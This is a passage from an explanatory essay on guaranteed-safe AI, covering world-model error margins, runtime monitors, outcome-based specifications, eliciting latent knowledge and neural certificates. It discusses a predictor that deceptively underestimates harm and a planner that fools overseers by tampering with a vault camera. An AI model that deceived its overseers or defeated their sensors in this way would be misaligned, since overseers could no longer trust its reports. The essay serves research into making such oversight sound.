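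They leave several other problems open, including how to estimate the posteriors with a neural network and how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the estimates. Later work at LawZero, Bengio's non-profit research organisation, takes up part of this. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the concern is that a predictor trained to estimate the posterior might instead learn to steer events, for example by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper proves that

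$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

If predictors are drawn at random before training and grouped by how well they fit the training objective, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could multiply it by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

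Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because sustained deception requires many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They also argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem assumes that these quantities are small and doesn't prove it.

The result also concerns a different error from $\epsilon$. It limits the chance that the predictor departs dangerously from the posterior, but not the chance that the posterior is wrong about the world. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They also exclude honest mistakes and adversarial questions. So we still have to trust the starting probabilities, the data and the way the system records harm. A planner that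 searches for the predictor's honest mistakes also remains a problem.

### Measuring how far the model is from the world

Engineers can also measure a model's errors and leave a margin for them. If the real car is never more than half a metre from where the model puts it, a proof that the modelled car stops at least half a metre short of an obstacle also covers the real car.

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical way to choose the margin. Suppose engineers make 999 test drives and record the largest gap between model and reality on each. If the next drive is of the same kind, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand, so it has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th smallest recorded gap. Each measurement covers a whole drive, so the error doesn't multiply over the steps.

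The important assumption is that the data are all of the same kind. According to the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), they must be independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails when a new controller takes a car to new places or when the season changes.

Several recent experiments prove properties of camera-based controllers by replacing the camera with a trained generator. The verifier follows a set of states through the generator, the controller and the equations of motion to calculate every state the system could reach.

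*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that generates exactly one image per state. Starting from 20 states, the resulting trajectories differed from those produced with the original images by an average of 0.07% to 0.8% of the state range on three simple control tasks, and by 4.45% on a braking task. The paper's method for dividing up the starting states also left fewer of them undecided. On a pole-balancing task, the undecided share fell from 21.88% to 8.18%.

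These differences are small, but they are averages rather than upper limits, so they can't serve as the margin in a proof. They also may not carry over to another controller, because the training rewarded images that made this controller act as it would on the originals. When the researchers gave that goal far more weight, the image error grew to as much as 10.8 times its original level, yet the trajectories stayed close. They observe that the model then fits the controller's behavior rather than the camera's images. Anyone who retrains the controller should therefore measure the errors again.

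Drawing one image per state makes the proofs tighter, but it leaves out variation in light and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so that a proof covers a range of them. That seems better for safety, since a proof for noon light may not hold at dusk.

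They tested whether a car stops before it hits a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to settle each one:

| Model of the camera | Verifier | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older greyscale generator | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Older greyscale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
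| New colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller, because the benchmark's braking force is too weak to stop in time from nearly a third of the starting states. All but three of the undecided cells in the last row are undecided because the verifier had not yet reached them. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

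This is impressive progress for proofs about cameras, but the scale is still small. The images are 32×32 pixels and come from a driving simulator, and each proof covers about 12 seconds. More accurate networks are also harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe for a small network with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, but only ten cells for a larger network with an error of 0.17 metres.

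Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their world model's images match the simulator's, but no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera, so we have to trust that its images are close enough to the real ones. The unsafe results depend less on this trust, because engineers can take a failure that the verifier finds and try it on the real system.

Other researchers use sampling instead of proof to assess safety. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, alternate between training a controller and testing it statistically in simulation. The region they consider safe is 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a pole on a cart, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor drone. The controllers also did well in physical experiments, even under severe disturbances. But the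 larger region has a weaker guarantee, because sampling can miss a rare failure and the statistics describe the simulator rather than the physical system.

Delgrange (2026) proposes continuing to measure a model's error after deployment. Existing error estimates tend to assume that the data always come from the same distribution, or that the agent has already explored everywhere. As the agent's behaviour changes, it may reach situations where these estimates are unreliable. Delgrange would instead give each part of the model its own error estimate, which the agent updates as it collects data. The estimate would limit how far ahead the agent may plan. In the warehouse example, the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it.

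Delgrange points to *safe policy improvement* for changes to the agent's policy. The agent keeps a set of world models that are consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one in all of them. That would block the shortcut if one of those models contained forklifts. But existing methods need a lot of data and don't scale to general settings. They also guarantee only that the new policy is no worse than the old one, so it may still be unsafe if the old one was.

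The proposal is a research agenda, not a working system. It addresses the right weakness by tying the error estimate to the places the agent actually visits. We would still have to trust the estimate where the agent has little data, which is where a planner is most likely to find mistakes.

### Checking only that the system can recover

A *runtime monitor* compares the model's predictions with what happens and triggers a fallback when they disagree. Only the errors that the monitor misses or catches too late then count against the safety bound. Suppose the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps, and the monitor catches 99% of these errors in time for a safe fallback. The remaining error rate is one in a million steps, which raises the lower bound on the probability of staying safe for 10,000 steps from 0.37 to 0.99.

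*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the researchers represented with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate this model is, but a monitor could detect when real shots deviate from the simulation and switch to another controller.

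A table tennis robot can learn of an error afterwards because missing a shot does no harm, but a car may not get a second chance. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a car also cannot simply switch itself off, so it needs a backup that can bring it to a safe state. They also suggest approving a system for a limited time and then verifying it again. This makes each proof easier and lets engineers update the model, but a hundred runs of 100 steps still expose the system to 10,000 chances of error.

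The *simplex architecture* builds such a backup into the system. A powerful but unverified controller is normally in charge, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified one when danger is near. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an example from aviation, Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. In its fixed backup manoeuvre, the aircraft rolls its wings level and pulls up.

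*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance, which can be difficult. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller adds further commands that should bring the system to safety. A *decision module* checks the whole plan against a model of the system. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed.

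Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, 50 metres from an obstacle, and needs 25 metres to stop. The main controller proposes to drive on for another second. The car would travel 20 metres in that second and 25 more while braking, for a total of 45 metres, so the module accepts the plan. A second later, the obstacle is 30 metres away and the main controller again proposes to drive on for a second. This plan would also need 45 metres, so the module rejects it. The car instead follows the stored plan, which is to brake now, and stops 5 metres before the obstacle.

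Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the decision module replaces that plan only with another safe one. The system then always has a safe plan to follow. In one scenario, 15 F-16 aircraft had to cross a circle. Two collided when neural networks flew them directly, but with the decision module all 15 crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

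This greatly reduces what the world model has to predict, from a whole journey to whether the car can still stop after the next command. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this point to answer the objection that proofs will cover only short periods, since short proofs are enough if the system can always recover.

The decision module and its model remain in the trusted base. If the road is icy and the car needs 50 metres to stop, every check in the example is wrong and the car hits the obstacle. Mehmood and colleagues accept that their method needs an accurate model, but reply that conventional control theory needs one too. Their reply is reasonable for aircraft, whose motion engineers understand well. For the car, it would be sensible to add overapproximation by assuming the worst grip the road could offer. The sensors must also measure the car's speed and its distance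 from the obstacle correctly.

Replacing the safety check with a trained network can undo its benefit. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) tested a learned safety filter, which overrides the controller when a command looks unsafe. Only 46.4% of 1,000 runs stayed safe.

The method also needs a safe state that the system can reach and stay in, such as a car pulled over or a drone on the ground. But if an AI system publishes the design of a pathogen, a backup plan can't undo the publication. Before an irreversible action like this, the system would have to predict the consequences, which again requires a world model that covers much more than the next few seconds.

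## Can safety be specified by outcomes instead of by what a system perceives?

The stop-sign rule needed a specification network because it was a rule about pictures. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suggest writing rules about the whole system instead. They think a formal specification for a module that distinguishes people from other objects would be very hard to write and may be unnecessary. Their example of an easier rule is that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object.

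If the minimum is two metres, and $d_t$ is the distance from the car to the nearest obstacle at time $t$, the two kinds of rule look like this:

$$\text{perception: } g(x) = \text{yes} \rightarrow f(x) = \text{decelerate, for every picture } x$$
$$\text{outcome: } d_t \ge 2, \text{ for every time } t$$

The second rule contains no pictures or networks, and anyone can read it. It also treats perception errors more sensibly. If the car's camera network misses a cyclist, the car breaks the rule only if it then gets too close. The controller also doesn't have to brake at another network's false alarms.

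An outcome-based specification can cover even stop signs. An engineer who models a road decides where its signs stand, so "there is a stop sign 40 metres ahead" is a fact about the model's state, and nobody has to recognise the sign in a picture. The rule is then that the car must stop before the sign. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Seshia, endorse the system-level approach for vehicles because engineers can formalise a vehicle's safety even where they can't formalise correct object detection.

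The car still steers by its camera, however. Proving anything about $d_t$ requires knowing how the car will act in each situation, which depends on its network's output for the camera image. The generators in the previous section were one way to model this. A simpler way is to measure how often the network is wrong.

### From misclassified pictures to a chance of failure

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, specified safety by outcomes for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, takes colour pictures of 360×200 pixels. From each picture it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading relative to it, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The two safety rules are that the aircraft must never be more than 8 metres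 from the centreline and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

The researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They divided positions into five ranges and headings into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled pictures, and counted its answers. These are the counts for heading:

| True heading | Classified as straight | Classified as left | Classified as right |
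|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

TaxiNet got 70% of headings and 62% of positions right. The percentages serve as probabilities in a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. At each step, the chain draws TaxiNet's answer at random from the table row for the aircraft's true state. The controller chooses a turn based on that answer, and simple equations of motion give the next state.

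The probability of one failure can be calculated by hand from the published figures. The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. TaxiNet classifies the position correctly with probability 0.842 and the heading as left with probability 0.304. Both happen with probability $0.842 \times 0.304 = 0.256$, and the controller then turns right unnecessarily. The aircraft is now to the right of the centreline and heading right. TaxiNet classifies it as centred with probability 0.339 and as heading left with probability 0.107, so both happen with probability 0.036. The controller turns right again, which takes the aircraft past the permitted angle. This path has a probability of $0.256 \times 0.036$, or about 0.9%, and rarer paths bring the chance of failure within two steps to about 1%.

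A *model checker* adds up all such paths automatically. PRISM, which Păsăreanu and colleagues used, took less than a tenth of a second to check a rule over 30 steps. It is so fast because the size of the table depends on how many outputs the network can produce, not on how many neurons it has. The method would therefore work for a network of any size, whereas solvers that analyse networks neuron by neuron scale poorly to large ones.

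The researchers also tried a runtime monitor that rejects pictures when TaxiNet's internal activity matches patterns associated with large errors. It accepted 82% of the pictures, and on those TaxiNet got 76% of headings right. Using the monitor lowered the calculated chance of breaking either rule.

### What the error rates leave out

No network defines a term in these specifications, but the learned part still enters the analysis as a table of measured frequencies. This is an improvement because people can read the table and check a label such as "three metres left of the centreline" with a measuring instrument. But the result depends on the table's accuracy, and Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the pictures are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same in operation.

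Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, show how much this assumption matters. They split the TaxiNet pictures into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet got 91.25% of headings right in the bright pictures and 53.87% in the dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case chance that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline during two stretches of 20 steps each, if it starts on the centreline and heading straight with a probability of at least 90%:

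| Lighting | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All pictures pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and little more than half the true figure for darkness, although the calculation behind it is correct. Watson and colleagues also give a rule for conditions whose order isn't known in advance. If the chance of failure in each stretch is at most $\epsilon$, whatever the lighting, then the chance of failure over $k$ stretches is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. The system must also end each stretch within the range of starting states assumed for it. Somebody still has to list the conditions, and the bound doesn't cover fog if nobody collected pictures of fog.

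The Markov chain also draws each answer independently, but consecutive pictures from a real camera are nearly identical. In the two-step failure, TaxiNet gave the same wrong answer twice, "centred and heading left". If glare caused the first mistake and was certain to cause the second, the probability of that path would be 26% instead of 0.9%.

The chain can also miss rare errors. TaxiNet never classified a left heading as right, so the chain assigns that mistake zero probability. With 2,101 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.14%, by the same reasoning as for a stop-sign detector with no observed misses. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for their results, but they left out transitions they had never observed, and the calculation could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

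More recent methods build this uncertainty into the model by giving each error rate a range. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses such ranges to design a *shield*, which blocks actions that may be unsafe. Suppose an action is safe only if the aircraft is left of the centreline, and earlier pictures put the chance of this at 40% to 60%. The network now outputs "left". It does so 70% to 90% of the time when the aircraft is on the left, and 20% to 40% of the time when it isn't. With these numbers, which come from the paper's worked example, the updated chance is between 54% and 87%. A shield that requires at least 60% blocks the action, because the chance could be as low as 54%.

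The table has a separate row for each true state, so unlike an average error rate, it remains valid if a new controller takes the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often. New lighting would still change the rows, however. The fully sound version of the shield was also too slow for the largest models Scarbro and Mangal tested, and a faster, sampling-based version lacks the guarantee.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with new conditions by collecting data in the new environment and calculating how likely the error rates there are to fall within the old ranges. The guarantee then includes both a safety rate and a confidence in that rate, for example 95% confidence that at least 99% of runs are safe. If the new environment differs too much, the confidence falls, which is much better than a proof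 that gives no sign that conditions have changed, such as from daylight to darkness.

### Searching for the perception errors that matter

Outcome rules are useful even when nobody can prove that a system meets them. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, look for failures in an emergency-braking system that must stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle ahead. A colour picture of 1000×600 pixels can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ values, which is too many to search. Dreossi and colleagues therefore first simulate the car with two imaginary classifiers, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. If the car is safe with the first and unsafe with the second, its safety in that situation depends on perception. They search only those situations for pictures that the real classifier gets wrong, then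 check in the full simulation whether each mistake makes the car break the 5-metre rule. They acknowledge that the method can find failures but can't prove that there are none.

Seshia's group has continued this work with statistical estimates. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, simulated a neural driving controller 1,000 times on each of four pieces of road: a straight, a curve, an intersection and a roundabout. They combined the results to estimate how often the car would obey a rule on longer routes. For a rule against crawling for more than three consecutive steps, the combined estimate for a straight followed by an intersection was 70.7%, while simulating the whole route gave 67.5%. Most of the other estimates were similarly close, but one was off by 11.6 percentage points. The method works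 well only if the car tends to leave one piece of road in a state similar to those in which the simulations of the next piece began. It saves a lot of computation, but it only estimates how often the car obeys a rule in a simulator and doesn't guarantee a minimum rate on a real road.

### What if the outcome has no physical definition?

All these rules use distances, angles and speeds. Physics defines these quantities, so any engineer's model of a vehicle will have variables for them. The term "obstacle" is less clear. A plastic bag blowing across a motorway is an object, but a car that brakes hard to stay two metres away from it may cause a crash.

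"Harm" is much less clear. Some kinds of harm have physical stand-ins, such as a collision above a certain speed. But a household robot can also do harm by bringing someone the wrong pills or leaving a door unlocked, and no physical quantity covers all of these. Dalrymple and colleagues add that harm is vague, so people will disagree about whether a given person has been harmed. "Deception" is no easier to specify, because it depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener comes to believe.

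A formal rule about harm needs a link between the word "harm" and the states of the world model. If people wrote the model, they can write the link too. For example, a model of a hospital ward might have a variable for the dose each patient receives, and doctors could list the dangerous doses. A learned model may describe the same ward as millions of unlabelled numbers, and somebody has to work out which patterns among them mean that a patient is injured. The obvious method is to train a network on labelled examples. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the neural parts of a level 4 specification this way, as "learned bindings" between human concepts and physical states.

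Such a network is a specification oracle, like the stop-sign detector, except that it takes the model's states as input instead of pictures. This could be an advantage, because the model may represent things that no camera shows. But it is hard to train a network to detect those things when the people who label its examples can't see them.

### The camera that shows a diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this difficulty with an imaginary vault where an AI system protects a diamond from thieves. A predictor network forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. A planner then searches for actions whose forecasts look good to people, meaning that they show the diamond still on its pedestal at the end. Some of the actions are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that lets a thief take the diamond and makes the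 camera show a false picture would look as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

The predictor must represent the tampering, or it couldn't forecast the false picture. So the developers could train a second network, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train it on simple cases in which people know the answer. At least two reporters would answer correctly in all of those cases. The *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports where the diamond is. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video.

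| What happens | Camera shows diamond? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft with camera tampering that nobody can detect | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, which people can't label correctly. If people label such a case anyway, they will label it "yes", and training will favour the human simulator. The human simulator resembles the reasoning shortcuts of neuro-symbolic systems.

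In guaranteed-safe AI, a proof that "the diamond stays in the room" would be worthless if the reporter that defines those words is a human simulator. The proof would also hold for a plan that fools the camera, and a planner would choose such a plan if it found that easier than actually securing the diamond. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras and sensors is sensible, but expect that a sufficiently capable planner might defeat those too.

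The direct translator may also be hard to learn because the predictor might not use human concepts. In a simple case, the predictor has no variable for "the diamond" but tracks what is at each point in space, so the translator only has to search those points. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy representations that people wouldn't recognise as concepts. An ontology is the set of things a model uses to describe the world, and they call the task of finding the right correspondence between the AI's ontology and a human's *ontology identification*. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of their work, presents this mapping as the core difficulty.

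They considered several ways to make training prefer the direct translator, and found a case in which each could fail:

- **Penalise complicated reporters.** A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, and a translator only needs a dictionary. But if the predictor describes the world in enough detail, the dictionary may be longer than the model of human reasoning.
- **Penalise reporters that read the predicted video.** A translator can read the diamond's location from an earlier stage of the calculation. But the predictor may work out that people will be fooled before it works out whether the theft succeeds, so a bad reporter can answer early as well.
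- **Penalise inconsistent answers.** A human simulator may report tampering in one case and miss it in another that is almost the same. But a reporter could also learn to keep its false answers consistent.

These are worst cases, and Christiano and colleagues didn't claim that they are likely. Training might well produce a direct translator, but a guarantee requires some reason to believe that it has.

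### Has anyone solved it?

Nobody has a general solution, and a recent theorem rules out one kind. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider training in which an evaluator rewards a system for its answers, and which does not favor any one system among those that perform equally well. If the evaluator would make a mistake in any situation outside the training data, such training may produce a system that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will imitate the evaluator.

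The theorem proves less than the title suggests. When the training feedback is perfect, it shows only that honesty isn't guaranteed, and it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network or favour some solutions over others. But Friedl and colleagues also make the problem easier by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Without that assumption, they note, it is unclear what an honest answer would be to a question about something the AI's model doesn't contain.

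*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites earlier work that, without using labels, found patterns in language models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. It instead proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it which quality applies, and then asking it in deployment to act as if the evaluator were ideal. This may help, but no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could learn to satisfy a slightly more careful human who would still believe the camera.

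The safest reporter would answer "yes" only when the evidence rules out "no". A commenter on the forum post *implications of automated ontology identification* points out that two worlds could agree on every labelled case but differ on whether the diamond is safe in some new one. No method can tell from the labels which world it is in, so a reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" in the new case. These refusals don't break a safety guarantee, since a vault that rejects good plans is still secure. But it would reject most plans too complicated for people to follow, and the owner wanted a capable AI because it could find such plans.

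## Which learned components can be checked instead of trusted?

Nobody can check the reporter's answers about the diamond in the cases that matter most, so the vault's owner has to trust it. Other learned components give answers that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them by multiplying, wherever they came from.

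A developer can keep a learned component out of the trusted base if somebody can state exactly what makes its output correct and a simple program can test each output against that statement. A network that searches for proofs meets both conditions, because fixed rules define a valid proof and a proof checker can apply them. The stop-sign detector fails the first condition, since nobody can state exactly which pictures contain a stop sign.

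Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply this idea to a model's individual answers. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to prove that its answer is right. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21, and the proof can consist of the numbers −3 and 7, because

$$(-3 \times 1071) + (7 \times 462) = 21.$$

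To verify that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, a checker only has to confirm that 21 divides both numbers and that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides the left side of that equation, so it can't be greater than 21. A model may fail to produce a valid proof, but no model can get a wrong answer past this check. High average accuracy doesn't guarantee that the particular answer a user needs is correct.

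### A certificate from two neurons

The same approach works for behaviour over time. Suppose a world model describes a car's distance from the centre of its lane, with positive numbers for the right and negative numbers for the left. According to the model, the controller halves this distance at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$$

Engineers can prove that the car settles in the centre with a Lyapunov function $V$, the energy-like certificate that also works for the pendulum. It must be zero at the centre, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. A ReLU network with two neurons can provide one:

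$$V(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

The checker considers two cases. If $x$ is positive, $V$ falls from $x$ to $0.5x$, and if $x$ is negative, $V$ falls from $-x$ to $-0.5x$. This completes the proof, which doesn't depend on how the network was trained. If training had produced only $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the checker would have rejected it, because at $x = -1$ that network outputs zero although the car is a metre from the centre.

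If the real car oversteers, so that the true factor is 1.05 instead of 0.5, the certificate is still valid for the model but guarantees nothing about the real car. A car that starts one metre from the centre would be more than two metres away after 15 steps.

Here too, engineers can use a sound overapproximation. The function $|x|$ falls for every factor between −1 and 1, so the certificate also works for a model that gives only a range of factors, such as 0.2 to 0.9. The certificate covers the real car as long as the true factor stays in that range.

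### Certificates in practice

Researchers have trained networks to serve as several kinds of certificate, each with its own conditions for the checker:

| What it proves | Certificate | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|---|
| The system settles at a resting point | Lyapunov function | The value is zero there, positive elsewhere and falls along every path |
| The system never enters an unsafe region | Barrier certificate | The value is at most zero at every starting point, positive throughout the unsafe region and falling wherever it equals zero |
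| Some event keeps happening | Ranking function | The value falls at every step without the event, and cannot fall forever |
| The system reaches a goal safely with probability at least $p$ | Reach-avoid supermartingale | The value is never negative, starts at no more than 1, is at least $1/(1-p)$ in the unsafe region and falls on average until the system reaches the goal |

In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020), Abate, Ahmed and colleagues find Lyapunov functions by alternating between training and checking. A learner trains a network to meet the Lyapunov conditions at a sample of points, and a solver then searches the whole region for a point where the network breaks them. Any such point joins the sample, and training starts again. For one system with two variables, a network with two hidden neurons passed the check in the third round, after the solver had found two counterexamples.

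They compared their method with three others on four systems of two or three variables. Their method found a certificate for each system in 0.3 to 33 seconds, over much wider regions than two of the others did. But in the slowest case the solver took nearly all of the 33 seconds, and runs using networks with two hidden layers often timed out on large regions.

Engineers can also train a controller together with its certificate, as Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) do in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*. A solver checks the pair, so nobody has to trust either network. Their method covers combinations of goals, such as reaching a region, staying there and avoiding another region on the way.

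Digital hardware is a larger test. *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a buffer that fills with data packets and then empties. The specification requires it to become full again and again. A network assigns each state a number that falls with every tick of the clock until the buffer is full. The number can't fall forever, so the buffer must fill eventually. This proof covers any number of steps, whereas engineers often check only a fixed number when full verification is too slow.

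The networks had just two hidden layers, of eight and five neurons. Giacobbe and colleagues gave each tool five hours for each of 194 tasks, drawn from ten hardware designs:

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Neural certificates | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool | 156 |
| nuXmv, an academic tool | 117 |
| ABC, an academic tool | 57 |

These results are impressive for such small networks. Training never succeeded on one design, a display controller, for which the commercial tool completed all ten tasks. That failure wasted time but created no false assurance, because a proof requires a valid certificate.

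On 97% of the tasks in the experiment, checking the certificate took longer than training it. Checking is easy only in comparison with settling the question without a certificate, which took other tools longer.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale, a certificate for systems with random disturbances. If engineers want a 99% chance of reaching the goal safely, the certificate's value must start at 1 or less and be at least 100 anywhere unsafe. The value is never negative and doesn't rise on average, so it has at most a 1% chance of climbing from 1 to 100. Žikelić and colleagues trained controllers with such certificates for three control tasks. The averages depend on the disturbances in the model, so a certificate based on light winds gives no assurance in a storm.

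A 2025 overview, Abate's *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, extends this scheme to more complicated requirements on a system's behaviour over time. It also describes results showing that, for some properties, a certificate exists whenever the property holds. Training needs only samples of the system's behaviour, but the final check uses full knowledge of the model. This is a serious restriction for guaranteed-safe AI, because if the world model is a large network, the solver has to analyse that network as well as the certificate.

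### Making network verifiers show their work

Tools that verify neural networks are themselves complicated programs, and eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one faulty answer. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature tool directly as close to infeasible. The alternative is to make the tool produce a certificate for each result.

The redness example shows what such a certificate contains. With the retrained controller, one combination of neurons allows a violation only if $x > 0.5$ and $x \le 0.4$. Writing the first condition as $-x < -0.5$ and adding the two gives $0 < -0.1$, which is false. In general, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality, chosen so that the multiplied inequalities add up to an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

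A full certificate needs one contradiction for every branch of the search and a record that the branches cover all combinations. Researchers have built a checker for such certificates for Marabou, the tool that Xie and colleagues extended, and proved the checker correct. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time to check one contradiction grows in proportion to the size of the inequalities. Certificates remove the need to trust the search, but a search with billions of branches may produce a certificate with billions of parts, so they don't make large networks easy to verify.

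### How strong must the verifier be?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of the guarantee they give:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random |
| 4 | Searches automatically for failures, using only the system's outputs |
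| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states to guide the search |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines the coverage of level 6 with the guided search of level 5 |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a limited time |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

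"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" states that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. This is sensible because the guarantee from a level 6 or 7 verifier holds only for an infinite search, and every real search is finite. But the paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI also accepts estimates that converge on a sound bound, which verifiers at levels 6 and 7 can produce. A system could therefore qualify as guaranteed safe without having what the paper calls a strong guarantee.

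Level 8 also seems too weak against a capable planner, which may seek out cases the verifier hasn't covered. Level 9 is the first level at which the bound holds whatever the planner does, at least within the world model.

For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient. People don't have to read a long proof if they can read the program that checks it, which can be "just a few hundred lines of human-written code". They cite Metamath, a proof system with very simple rules.

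### Who checks the checker?

Few people do their proofs in a system that simple. Lean's kernel supports a richer logic, so it has more places for mistakes. The July 2026 bug was in its treatment of nested data types, which contain themselves inside another type. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the kernel dropped some parameters of these types from its working copy before checking them. An attacker could hide an invalid expression in one of these parameters and use it to prove "False". The ordinary route into Lean would have caught the expression, but an attacker can send it to the kernel directly.

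Lean's maintainers released a fix an hour after receiving a short version of the proof. The independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the false Collatz disproof, but the copy used was out of date. Nanoda's developers had fixed the relevant fault a week before the Lean report.

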